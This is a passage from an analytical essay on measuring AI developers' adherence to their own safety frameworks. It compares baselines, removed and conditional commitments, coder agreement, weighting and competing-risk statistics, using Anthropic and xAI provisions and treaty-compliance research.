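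Strengthened provisions need one more outcome, for a developer that meets the old text but fails the new text. Such a case is an ordinary breach of the current rule.

Coders may also be more certain of one judgement than the other. Zhu found that in June 2026 xAI replaced its 50% limit on the MASK honesty test with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If xAI now released a model that lied 60% of the time on the test, coders could say that it had failed the old text, but they might have to mark compliance with the new text as unknown.

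### Choosing the baseline

The grid depends on what "old text" means, and after several revisions there are at least four candidates.

The first version is the easiest to identify and the hardest for the developer to influence afterwards. It can also be considerably stricter than the second. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required a pause where version 2.0 let the company use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu codes this as a weakening that Anthropic did not announce, sixteen months before the company openly withdrew its broader commitment. According to GovAI, version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 replaced this exception with the broader clause about competitors that lacked equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had lowered its safeguards because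 of a merely careless rival, it might have complied with version 2.0 but violated version 1.0.

Scoring against the strongest version appeals to people who think a developer should never weaken its commitments. But it is often unclear which version was strongest, since many revisions tighten one rule and loosen another. A coder who combines the strictest sentences from each version is scoring against a text the developer never published.

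For an individual, the fairest baseline is the version in force when that person relied on the commitment. An engineer who joined Anthropic in November 2024 relied on version 2.0, and one who joined a year earlier relied on version 1.0. This works for an individual complaint, but a public tally cannot use a different baseline for every reader.

Scoring compliance against the version in force when training began would stop a developer from adjusting its rules to a model it has already tested. This is the nearest equivalent to the cutoff in clinical trials. But it is unworkable as a general baseline, because developers seldom disclose when training began and many provisions do not concern a particular model.

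The best default is to score compliance against the first version of each provision and treat each later strengthening as a separate provision. Suppose a developer promises one outside test in 2024, adds two more in 2025, and goes back to one in 2026. The coder records the 2024 promise as unchanged and the 2025 addition as removed. This captures the retreat without implying that the developer promised three tests from the start. It also gives a developer that experiments with stricter rules more chances to be marked down, which is a reason to show how long each addition lasted.

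### When work on a model straddles a revision

A developer may train a model under one version of its framework, use it internally under a second and release it under a third. If coders score all of this conduct against the version in force at release, they could excuse earlier conduct that broke a rule the developer has since revised, and if they use the version in force when training began, they would judge later decisions by a text that had already been replaced.

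It is better to date the act that a provision governs. Suppose Anthropic had begun training a model on 10 January 2026, started using it internally on 1 March and released it on 20 April. Version 2.2 would have governed the training until 23 February, and version 3.0 would have governed it after that. Internal use would have begun under version 3.0 and continued under version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April and would have governed the release. When judging compliance against the old text, the coder would apply the baseline to all three acts.

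This can split one activity into two entries. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training a model at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security until that security was in place. If Anthropic had lacked that security in January, it would have broken the promise before the 24 February revision, and publishing version 3.0 would not have undone the breach.

When coders don't know a date, they can score compliance against each version of the commitment that might have applied. If every version gives the same result, they can record that result. Otherwise the outcome is unknown.

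The same approach works for thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. When a company reports that a model did not cross a threshold, the coder has to check which threshold the company used, because a finding under a new threshold does not show whether the model crossed the old one.

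### When a rule becomes a goal or a recommendation

In version 2.2, Anthropic required security against theft by state-level attackers for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends roughly this level of security to the whole industry. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, among other measures.

Zhu treats a provision that now appears only among the recommendations as relocated. That label is misleading if it suggests that the duty still exists. The provision used to be a requirement for Anthropic. It is now a recommendation for frontier developers in general, which Anthropic has said it cannot promise to follow alone.

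Coders can settle most such cases by asking what the company itself would now have to do:

- If it still has the same aim but calls it a goal, the provision is weakened. Missing the goal is not a breach of the new text, though it may still fail the old one.
- If it has to follow the recommendation only in certain circumstances, the provision is weakened by an added condition.
- If it has no duty left, the provision is removed, with a note that the wording survives as advice.

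The security requirement is an example of an added condition. Under its appendix on competitors, Anthropic must still seek comparable protection in some situations. As GovAI describes the reversal, the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs.

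### What to do with removed commitments

A scorer can leave removed commitments out, count them as broken or report them separately.

If scorers leave out removed commitments, they avoid judging a developer by rules it no longer has and filling the tally with those that are obsolete. But the developer then decides which commitments are counted, and it has the most to gain from deleting those it is about to break.

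Counting every removal as a breach takes away that advantage and is simple to apply, but it often records breaches that did not happen. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them by any other means. Zhu found no counterpart in version 3.0. If Anthropic never faced that situation, it did not break the promise, and counting the removal as a breach would be wrong. The rule would also treat a company that openly retires an outdated test the same as one that secretly skips a test it still promises.

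Reporting removals as a separate class avoids both errors. Readers can see that the developer used to promise something, that it stopped, and whether it has since acted against the old promise. However, the result no longer fits into one number, and a newspaper may quote the percentage without the list beside it. Coders also have to agree on which provisions have really been removed. This is still the best of the three options, provided that the number of removals appears next to the adherence rate and not in an appendix. The next section gives the rates under each option.

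Coders should keep scoring a developer's conduct after it removes a commitment. If the developer later does what the old text forbade, the commitment's entry changes from "removed" to "removed, and conduct failed the old text". If the developer still does what it had promised, it gets credit.

### Conditional promises deleted before they applied

The weights example raises a question of logic. A conditional commitment has the form "if C happens, we will do A". A developer breaks it by conduct only if C happens and the developer does not do A:

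breach = C and not A

If a developer promises to do A if C happens, and deletes the promise before C happens, it has neither breached the promise nor kept it. A conditional promise assures people about the future, and the developer has withdrawn that assurance. This is so even though formal logic treats "if C, then A" as true whenever C is false. Similarly, an insurer that cancels a ten-year fire policy after three years without a fire has not refused a claim, but it has provided only three of the ten years of cover.

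A commitment removed before its condition was met should be coded as "removed while untriggered", which counts as neither kept nor broken. If the condition is met later, coders can judge the developer's response against the old text in the usual way.

Counting a commitment as kept by companies it doesn't apply to would inflate scores, as happened with the White House commitment on labelling AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 83.9% among the eight companies that made audio or image models, against 92.2% among all sixteen.

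A deletion can also make it harder to find out whether C has happened. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic no longer has to determine whether its models have crossed that threshold, so outsiders have less evidence about it. After February 2026, coders should mark the condition as unknown rather than unmet, unless they have other evidence.

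Anthropic may have met this withdrawn provision anyway. In its August report, Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it is likely to mitigate harm from misalignment it already knows about. That is close to what the old text required. To give credit for it, coders would have to decide whether the argument shows that the risks are acceptable by the standard of version 2.2. They should apply the same test to any other developer that publishes a similar document.

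### Agreement between coders

Coders should record their answers before they discuss them and give a source and a quotation for each one, as Wang and colleagues did. A third person can settle the remaining disagreements. The published tally should include the level of agreement for each step, because an overall figure could hide a step on which coders barely agree.

The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

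α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff suggests 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Two AI models recoded a sample of 50 entries from Zhu. Compared with the original coding, they scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change mattered, and both scored 0.92 on the change's label. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on how fully the developer had announced the change.

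These results suggest that the labels are usable but that the classes of notice need clearer definitions. Zhu's own figures support the second point. After the disputed entries were re-examined, the share of changes classed as wholly silent fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many of them as partial notice.

The tests provide less evidence about whether human coders would agree. No human coded the texts independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. All the AI coders were Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the developers in the study. Zhu has published the materials, so human coders could repeat the exercise.

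### Weighting by importance

If every provision counts equally, a promise to publish a changelog has the same weight as a promise to stop training a dangerous model. A scorer may want to give the promise to stop training more weight.

Even an unweighted tally gives more weight to commitments that are divided into more indicators. Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitment on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on outside reports of vulnerabilities into two. Each indicator was worth one point, so the first commitment counted three and a half times as much as the second, although no one had claimed it was that much more important.

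Even when scoring weights are disclosed, reasonable people will choose different ones. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to four areas of risk management, which puts Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. If the area covering safeguards counted double, Meta would stay at 21% and Google DeepMind would move ahead, at about 22%.

Scorers should set the weights from the baseline text before they look at any developer's conduct, and a provision should keep its original weight after a revision. Otherwise a developer could reduce an important rule to a minor one, and the scorer would treat the loss as minor. Scorers should also publish the unweighted result.

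### How a developer could game the rules

A developer that knows the coding rules can write its framework to suit them. A company that had never heard of the tally could make some of the same choices innocently, so the remedies should not depend on proving a motive.

| Coding rule | How a developer could exploit it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The first version is the baseline | Publish a vague first version that no later text can weaken | Show how many firm provisions each developer started with |
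| Each checkable promise counts once | Divide easy promises into many sentences and combine hard ones | Let coders, not the document's layout, decide the split |
| Removed provisions form a separate class | Leave behind a sentence saying the company "may consider" the old measure | List provisions that no conduct can now violate beside the removed ones |
| Removed provisions count as broken | Keep the sentence and raise the threshold that triggers it | Trace thresholds as well as the duties attached to them |
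| The date of the act decides which text applies | Revise the text the day before acting | Judge the act against the baseline too |
| Untriggered provisions stay out of the rate | Postpone or narrow the test that would show the condition had occurred | Record who tested, when and how, and use "unknown" if nobody did |
| Unknown outcomes stay out of the rate | Disclose less | Publish the number of unknowns for each developer |

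The rule for untriggered provisions is probably the hardest to protect from abuse, because developers are under pressure to conclude that a condition with burdensome consequences has not been met. A coder can see that the company reported crossing no threshold, but may be unable to tell whether it looked hard enough.

Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem. A footnote in version 2.2 says that where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic will follow the judgement of its chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy, and aim to clarify the text in the next update. A company needs such a rule to make daily decisions, but if coders adopted it, the developer would decide what its own promises meant after the question had arisen. Before looking at what the company did, coders should instead write down what an ordinary reader would have understood the text to mean on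 the day it was published. If two coders read it differently, they should mark the provision as disputed and give the result under each reading.

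## How the choice of text changes measured adherence

Even when coders agree on what happened to each provision, their answers can give an adherence rate of 50%, 65% or 91%, depending on which text the scorer uses and how the scorer counts the provisions that changed.

### Four rates from one record

Suppose that coders know every outcome and that no provision is untriggered. They can then sort the provisions into four groups:

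- *u* provisions are unchanged since the baseline, and the developer kept *k* of them.
- *w* provisions are weaker than they were. The developer's conduct meets the new text of *w*₁ of them and the old text of *w*₀.
- *r* provisions are gone, though the developer's conduct still meets *r*₀ of them.
- *n* provisions are new since the baseline, and the developer kept *n*₁ of them.

A hypothetical developer started with 20 provisions. It left twelve unchanged, and it kept ten of those and broke two. It weakened five, and its conduct meets the new text of all five but the old text of only two. It removed three, and its conduct still meets one of them. It has added nothing yet, so *n* is zero.

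| Rule | Formula | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in force, with removed provisions dropped | (*k* + *w*₁ + *n*₁) ÷ (*u* + *w* + *n*) | 15/17 | 88% |
| Original text | (*k* + *w*₀ + *r*₀) ÷ (*u* + *w* + *r*) | 13/20 | 65% |
| Every weakening or removal counts as not kept | *k* ÷ (*u* + *w* + *r*) | 10/20 | 50% |
| Unchanged provisions only | *k* ÷ *u* | 10/12 | 83% |

The first two rates are 23 percentage points apart. If the scorer restores the three removed provisions but keeps the new wording of the weakened ones, the rate is 16/20, or 80%. Restoring the old wording as well lowers it to 65%. In this order, removal accounts for 8 points of the gap and weakening for 15. In the opposite order, removal accounts for 6 and weakening for 18, so the exact split doesn't mean much.

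The third rule gives a lower figure than scoring against the original text because it excludes three cases in which the developer kept doing what it had promised. The fourth avoids disputes about wording, but the developer chose which provisions to leave unchanged, and it had the least reason to change those that were easy to meet.

The choice of text can also reverse a ranking. A second developer that never revises its 20 provisions and complies with 16 of them scores 80% under every rule. That is 8 points behind the first developer on the version in force and 15 points ahead on the original text.

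### Adding easy promises

If the first developer adds six provisions that are easy to keep, and keeps them all, its rate on the version in force rises to 21/23, or 91%, although it has not fixed any of its earlier failures. With 23 such additions, the rate would rise to 38/40, or 95%.

The original-text rate for the first 20 provisions stays at 65%. But if a scorer treats the first version of each new provision as its original text, as the coding rules recommend, and pools the additions with the rest, the rate rises to 19/26, or 73%. Scoring against the original text therefore doesn't by itself stop padding from raising the score. Reporting the provisions of each starting year separately does, because the 2026 additions then cannot affect the score for 2023.

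### Amending every provision in time

If the developer had foreseen its two breaches and loosened both provisions first, its conduct would be the same, but its rate on the version in force, before any additions, would be 17/17. The rate for unchanged provisions would also rise to 100%, since the two failures would no longer be in that group. The other two rates would stay at 65% and 50%.

The general argument is short:

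1. Before each act, the developer checks the act against every provision in force.
2. If the act would fail a provision, the developer first amends or deletes that provision.
3. Every provision in force at the time of the act therefore permits it.
4. The developer has no failures, so it scores 100% as long as at least one provision remains.

None of these steps depends on what the act is. If the developer fails to meet *f* of its *m* original provisions, its adherence rate against the original text is (*m* − *f*) ÷ *m*, which can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Its rate against the version in force is 100% whatever *f* is.

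Real developers will not manage this perfectly, because they would have to foresee each failure and amend the text in time. Anthropic probably did not foresee that its 2024 evaluations would finish three days late. A required notice period would make the strategy harder. If a developer had to announce every amendment 30 days ahead, including any amendment to the notice rule, it could escape only the failures it foresaw a month in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets no such notice period.

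### When the rates agree, and when the original text gives the higher one

Let F be the rate on the version in force and B the original-text rate. If the developer has added no provisions, the difference between them is:

B − F = [(*r*₀ − *r*F) − (*w*₁ − *w*₀)] ÷ (*u* + *w* + *r*)

The first bracket is the number of removed provisions that the developer still honours, minus the number we would expect if it honoured them as often as its current ones. The second is the number of weakened provisions where its conduct meets the new text but not the old. In the example, the brackets come to about −1.6 and 3. Subtracting the second from the first gives −4.6, and dividing by 20 gives −0.23, the gap of 23 points.

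The rates agree if the developer has revised nothing. They also agree if it has removed no rules and still meets the old versions of any it has loosened. They can also agree by coincidence, when the two brackets are equal, so a match doesn't prove that the revisions were harmless.

The original-text rate is higher when a developer keeps doing what it no longer promises. If the invented developer had met the old wording of all eight weakened and removed provisions, it would have scored 18/20 (90%) on the original text, and its score on the version in force would still have been 15/17 (88%).

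Strengthening provisions can produce a much larger gap in the same direction, although the formula above does not include it. Suppose a developer tightens four of its 20 provisions, then meets the old wording of all 20 but not the stricter wording of those four. It scores 100% on the original text and 80% on the version in force.

### Removal as a competing event

The rates so far describe a single moment. Over several years, a developer may break some provisions and remove others. Once it removes a provision, nobody can observe the developer breaking it as a rule in force.

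Medical statisticians call this problem a competing risk. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. In a study of deaths from heart disease, for example, a patient who dies of cancer can no longer die of heart disease. In a tally of safety commitments, the event of interest is a breach and the competing event is the commitment's removal.

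Suppose a developer starts with 20 provisions, and coders record the first thing that happens to each. In any year, breaches come before removals.

| Year | In force and unbroken at the start | Broken | Removed | In force and unbroken at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The developer has broken five of the 20, or 25%. Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence, the probability that an event of a particular kind has happened by time *t*:

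share broken by *t* = Pr(*T* ≤ *t* and *D* = breach)

Here *T* is the time of the first event and *D* is its type.

A scorer might instead treat the nine removed provisions as ordinary dropouts, like patients who move away during a study. The standard method for dropouts, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the share that survives each year. In the first year 18 of 20 provisions escape a breach, and in the second 9 of 12 do. The estimated share broken is then:

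1 − (18/20 × 9/12) = 32.5%

This is higher than the 25% the developer actually broke. Austin and colleagues found the same kind of error when analyzing data on patients hospitalized with heart failure. Treating deaths from other causes as dropouts gave an estimate of 43.0% for cardiovascular death within five years, while the cumulative incidence was 36.8%.

The 32.5% is an estimate of the share of provisions the developer would have broken if it could not remove any. It is a poor estimate because the method assumes that the removed provisions were as likely to be broken as those that stayed, and a developer has most reason to remove a provision that it expects to break. The true figure could be anywhere from 25%, if the developer would have broken none of the nine removed provisions, to 70% (14/20), if it would have broken all of them, and the data cannot narrow that range. *Competing risks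 data in clinical oncology* explains that, for patients too, the hypothetical result is unknowable unless the two kinds of event are independent, and that nobody can test whether they are.

The share broken is accurate, but it can flatter a developer if it appears alone. In the heart-failure study, patients with cancer had a lower incidence of cardiac death, yet among patients still alive the rate of cardiac death was about the same with or without cancer. Cancer had not protected their hearts. Many of them presumably died of something else first. A developer that deletes its provisions quickly will likewise have few left to break. The remedy is to print the shares side by side:

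| Developer | Broken while in force | Removed unbroken | Still in force and unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| One that breaks seven of 20 and removes none | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Judged by the first column alone, the developer that removed almost half its promises looks better. With the full table, readers can decide whether the removals concern them more than the extra breaches. The second column should also show how many provisions had not been triggered when the developer removed them.

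The medical comparison fails in one respect, because a patient who has died of cancer cannot later die of heart disease, but a developer that has deleted a promise can still do what the promise ruled out. The table should therefore also give the number of removed provisions that the developer has since failed to meet. A scorer who uses the original text can keep observing compliance after a removal, unless the removal also ends the disclosures that the scorer relied on.

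### Eight real provisions

The same rules can be tried on a small table of acts by Anthropic and xAI, with one act per row. "Version in force" means the text that applied on the day of the act.

| Provision and date of baseline | Conduct | Version in force | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluate models every three months (2023) | Finished a round three days late in 2024 | Not met | Not met |
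| Anthropic: define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 (2023) | Released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without the promised tests in public | No duty | Not met, disputed |
| Anthropic: protect model weights against most insider risk (March 2025) | Security at the release of Claude Opus 4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: delay a release if safeguards are not ready (2023) | Held back a model in November 2026 | No duty | Met |
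| Anthropic: keep the current policy on its website (July 2026) | Policy still there in December 2026 | Met | Met |
| xAI: revise its draft framework within three months (February 2025) | Published the revision on 20 August 2025 | Not met | Not met |
| xAI: have outside experts test its safeguards (February 2025) | Released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 | No duty | Unknown |
| xAI: deploy only models that lie less than half the time on MASK (August 2025) | Released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% | Not met, disputed | Not met, disputed |

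The ASL-4 row is disputed because Anthropic may have had definitions that it did not publish. Anthropic later explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, but this difficulty was not wholly new in 2025, which weakens the explanation. Anthropic (2023) had already compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define one level at a time because it expected that definitions written too early would not last.

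xAI's missed deadline is the simplest breach in the ledger. According to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, the company had promised a revised policy by 10 May 2025. The date mattered because xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) left the choice of benchmarks and thresholds for malicious use to a future version. The revision that xAI (2025) eventually published came 102 days late.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the August criterion for deployment as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The quoted wording contains no exception for coding models, and Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the coding model's release as a violation. The cell in the MASK row remains marked "disputed" because xAI maintains that the threshold did not apply.

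The main rates leave out unknown cells and count disputed ones as they appear in the ledger. Each range runs from the rate with every unknown and disputed cell counted against the company to the rate with all of them counted in its favour.

| Rule | Calculation | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in force | 1/4 | 25% | 20–60% |
| Original text | 2/6 | 33% | 25–75% |
| Every weakening or removal counts as not kept | 1/8 | 12.5% | None |
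| Unchanged provisions only | 1/2 | 50% | None |

The third rule has no range because it doesn't require anyone to find out what the company did about a provision it changed.

Here the original text gives a higher rate than the version in force, the reverse of the invented example, because the delayed release counts as a kept promise under the old policy and is not counted under the new one. But the ranges overlap so much that it means little which rate is higher. Learning what Anthropic's security was like in May 2025, or whether outsiders tested xAI's safeguards, could change the rates more than the choice of text does.

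The selection of provisions affects the rates just as much as the choice of text. Most of these provisions are in the ledger because somebody complained about them, so breaches are heavily overrepresented. The promise about the website is included as an example of an easy provision, and without it the first two rates fall to 0/3 and 1/5.

The rates would also fall, to 1/5 and 2/7, if we counted xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card as a breach of the promise in its draft to share evaluation results. But Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) notes that the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it may not have covered Grok 4.

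Eight hand-picked provisions from two companies therefore give no adherence rate for the AI industry, and no reliable rate for either company. A three-day delay and a result 21.9 points over a limit also count as one failure each. The ledger is useful for checking that the rules can be applied to real cases, and for showing how many cells outsiders cannot fill.

### High compliance with undemanding promises

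A developer can also score well because it promised little, and scoring it against a different text will not correct for that. Political scientists have had a similar argument about treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars found that states generally comply with their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought it was weak evidence on whether enforcement was necessary.

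They compare the scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, finds about the same number in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, which a count of mistakes would not reveal. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to violate.

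The count leaves out the depth of the agreement, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The interim agreement from the first US–Soviet arms talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, so complying with that part took little effort. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it.

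Deeper agreements are harder to sustain. In one model of two states that each start with a 100% tariff, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The managerial school, as its critics call it, holds that states usually mean to comply and fall short mainly because of ambiguous wording, limited capacity, or social and economic changes they could not control. Anthropic's review of its first year fits this view well. Anthropic described the wording as ambiguous in two of its four shortfalls, and in a third it said its techniques could not yet make the predictions that the policy assumed. This is the company's own account, but nothing in it suggests a plan to cheat.

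A later exchange tested how much of a treaty's apparent effect comes from selection. IMF members can promise not to restrict current-account payments, such as payments for imports. Beth Simmons had estimated that this promise made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that states mostly join agreements they already have some interest in keeping, and estimated the effect at 13 points.

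Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and make them try harder when they are tempted not to. They also objected that von Stein had changed several parts of the model at once. When they varied only the correction for selection, the estimated effect fell from 13.7 points to 9.8 for countries with the most recent restrictions. On these figures, selection explains some of the effect but not most of it, though they thought her statistical method unreliable in any case.

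An AI developer, too, may fully intend to keep every promise it publishes and still publish mostly promises it expects to find easy. It can also rewrite the agreement alone afterwards, which a state usually cannot do, so it selects its promises when it writes them and again whenever it revises them. Revision is likely to remove the deepest provisions, because those become hard to keep. For example, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause but has had no reason to withdraw its promise to keep the policy on a website.

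Scoring against the original text undoes the second round but not the first. A developer that began with a summary of its existing practices, as IBM did, could score close to 100% on either text without changing anything it does. To show this, coders could borrow a rough measure that Downs and colleagues suggest for treaties, comparing the promise with the situation on the day the parties signed. For each provision, the coder would record whether the developer was already doing what it promised when it published the text, and the tally would give a separate adherence rate for the provisions it was not already meeting.

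Downs and colleagues admit that their measure is crude, and it could undervalue some promises. A commitment to continue an existing practice requires no change on the day of publication, but keeping it may require a large sacrifice two years later, when competitors have dropped the practice and the developer would like to do the same. Simmons and Hopkins think a formal commitment helps governments resist this kind of temptation. It can do the same for a developer only if deleting the commitment also hurts the developer, and a tally that drops deleted provisions reduces that harm.
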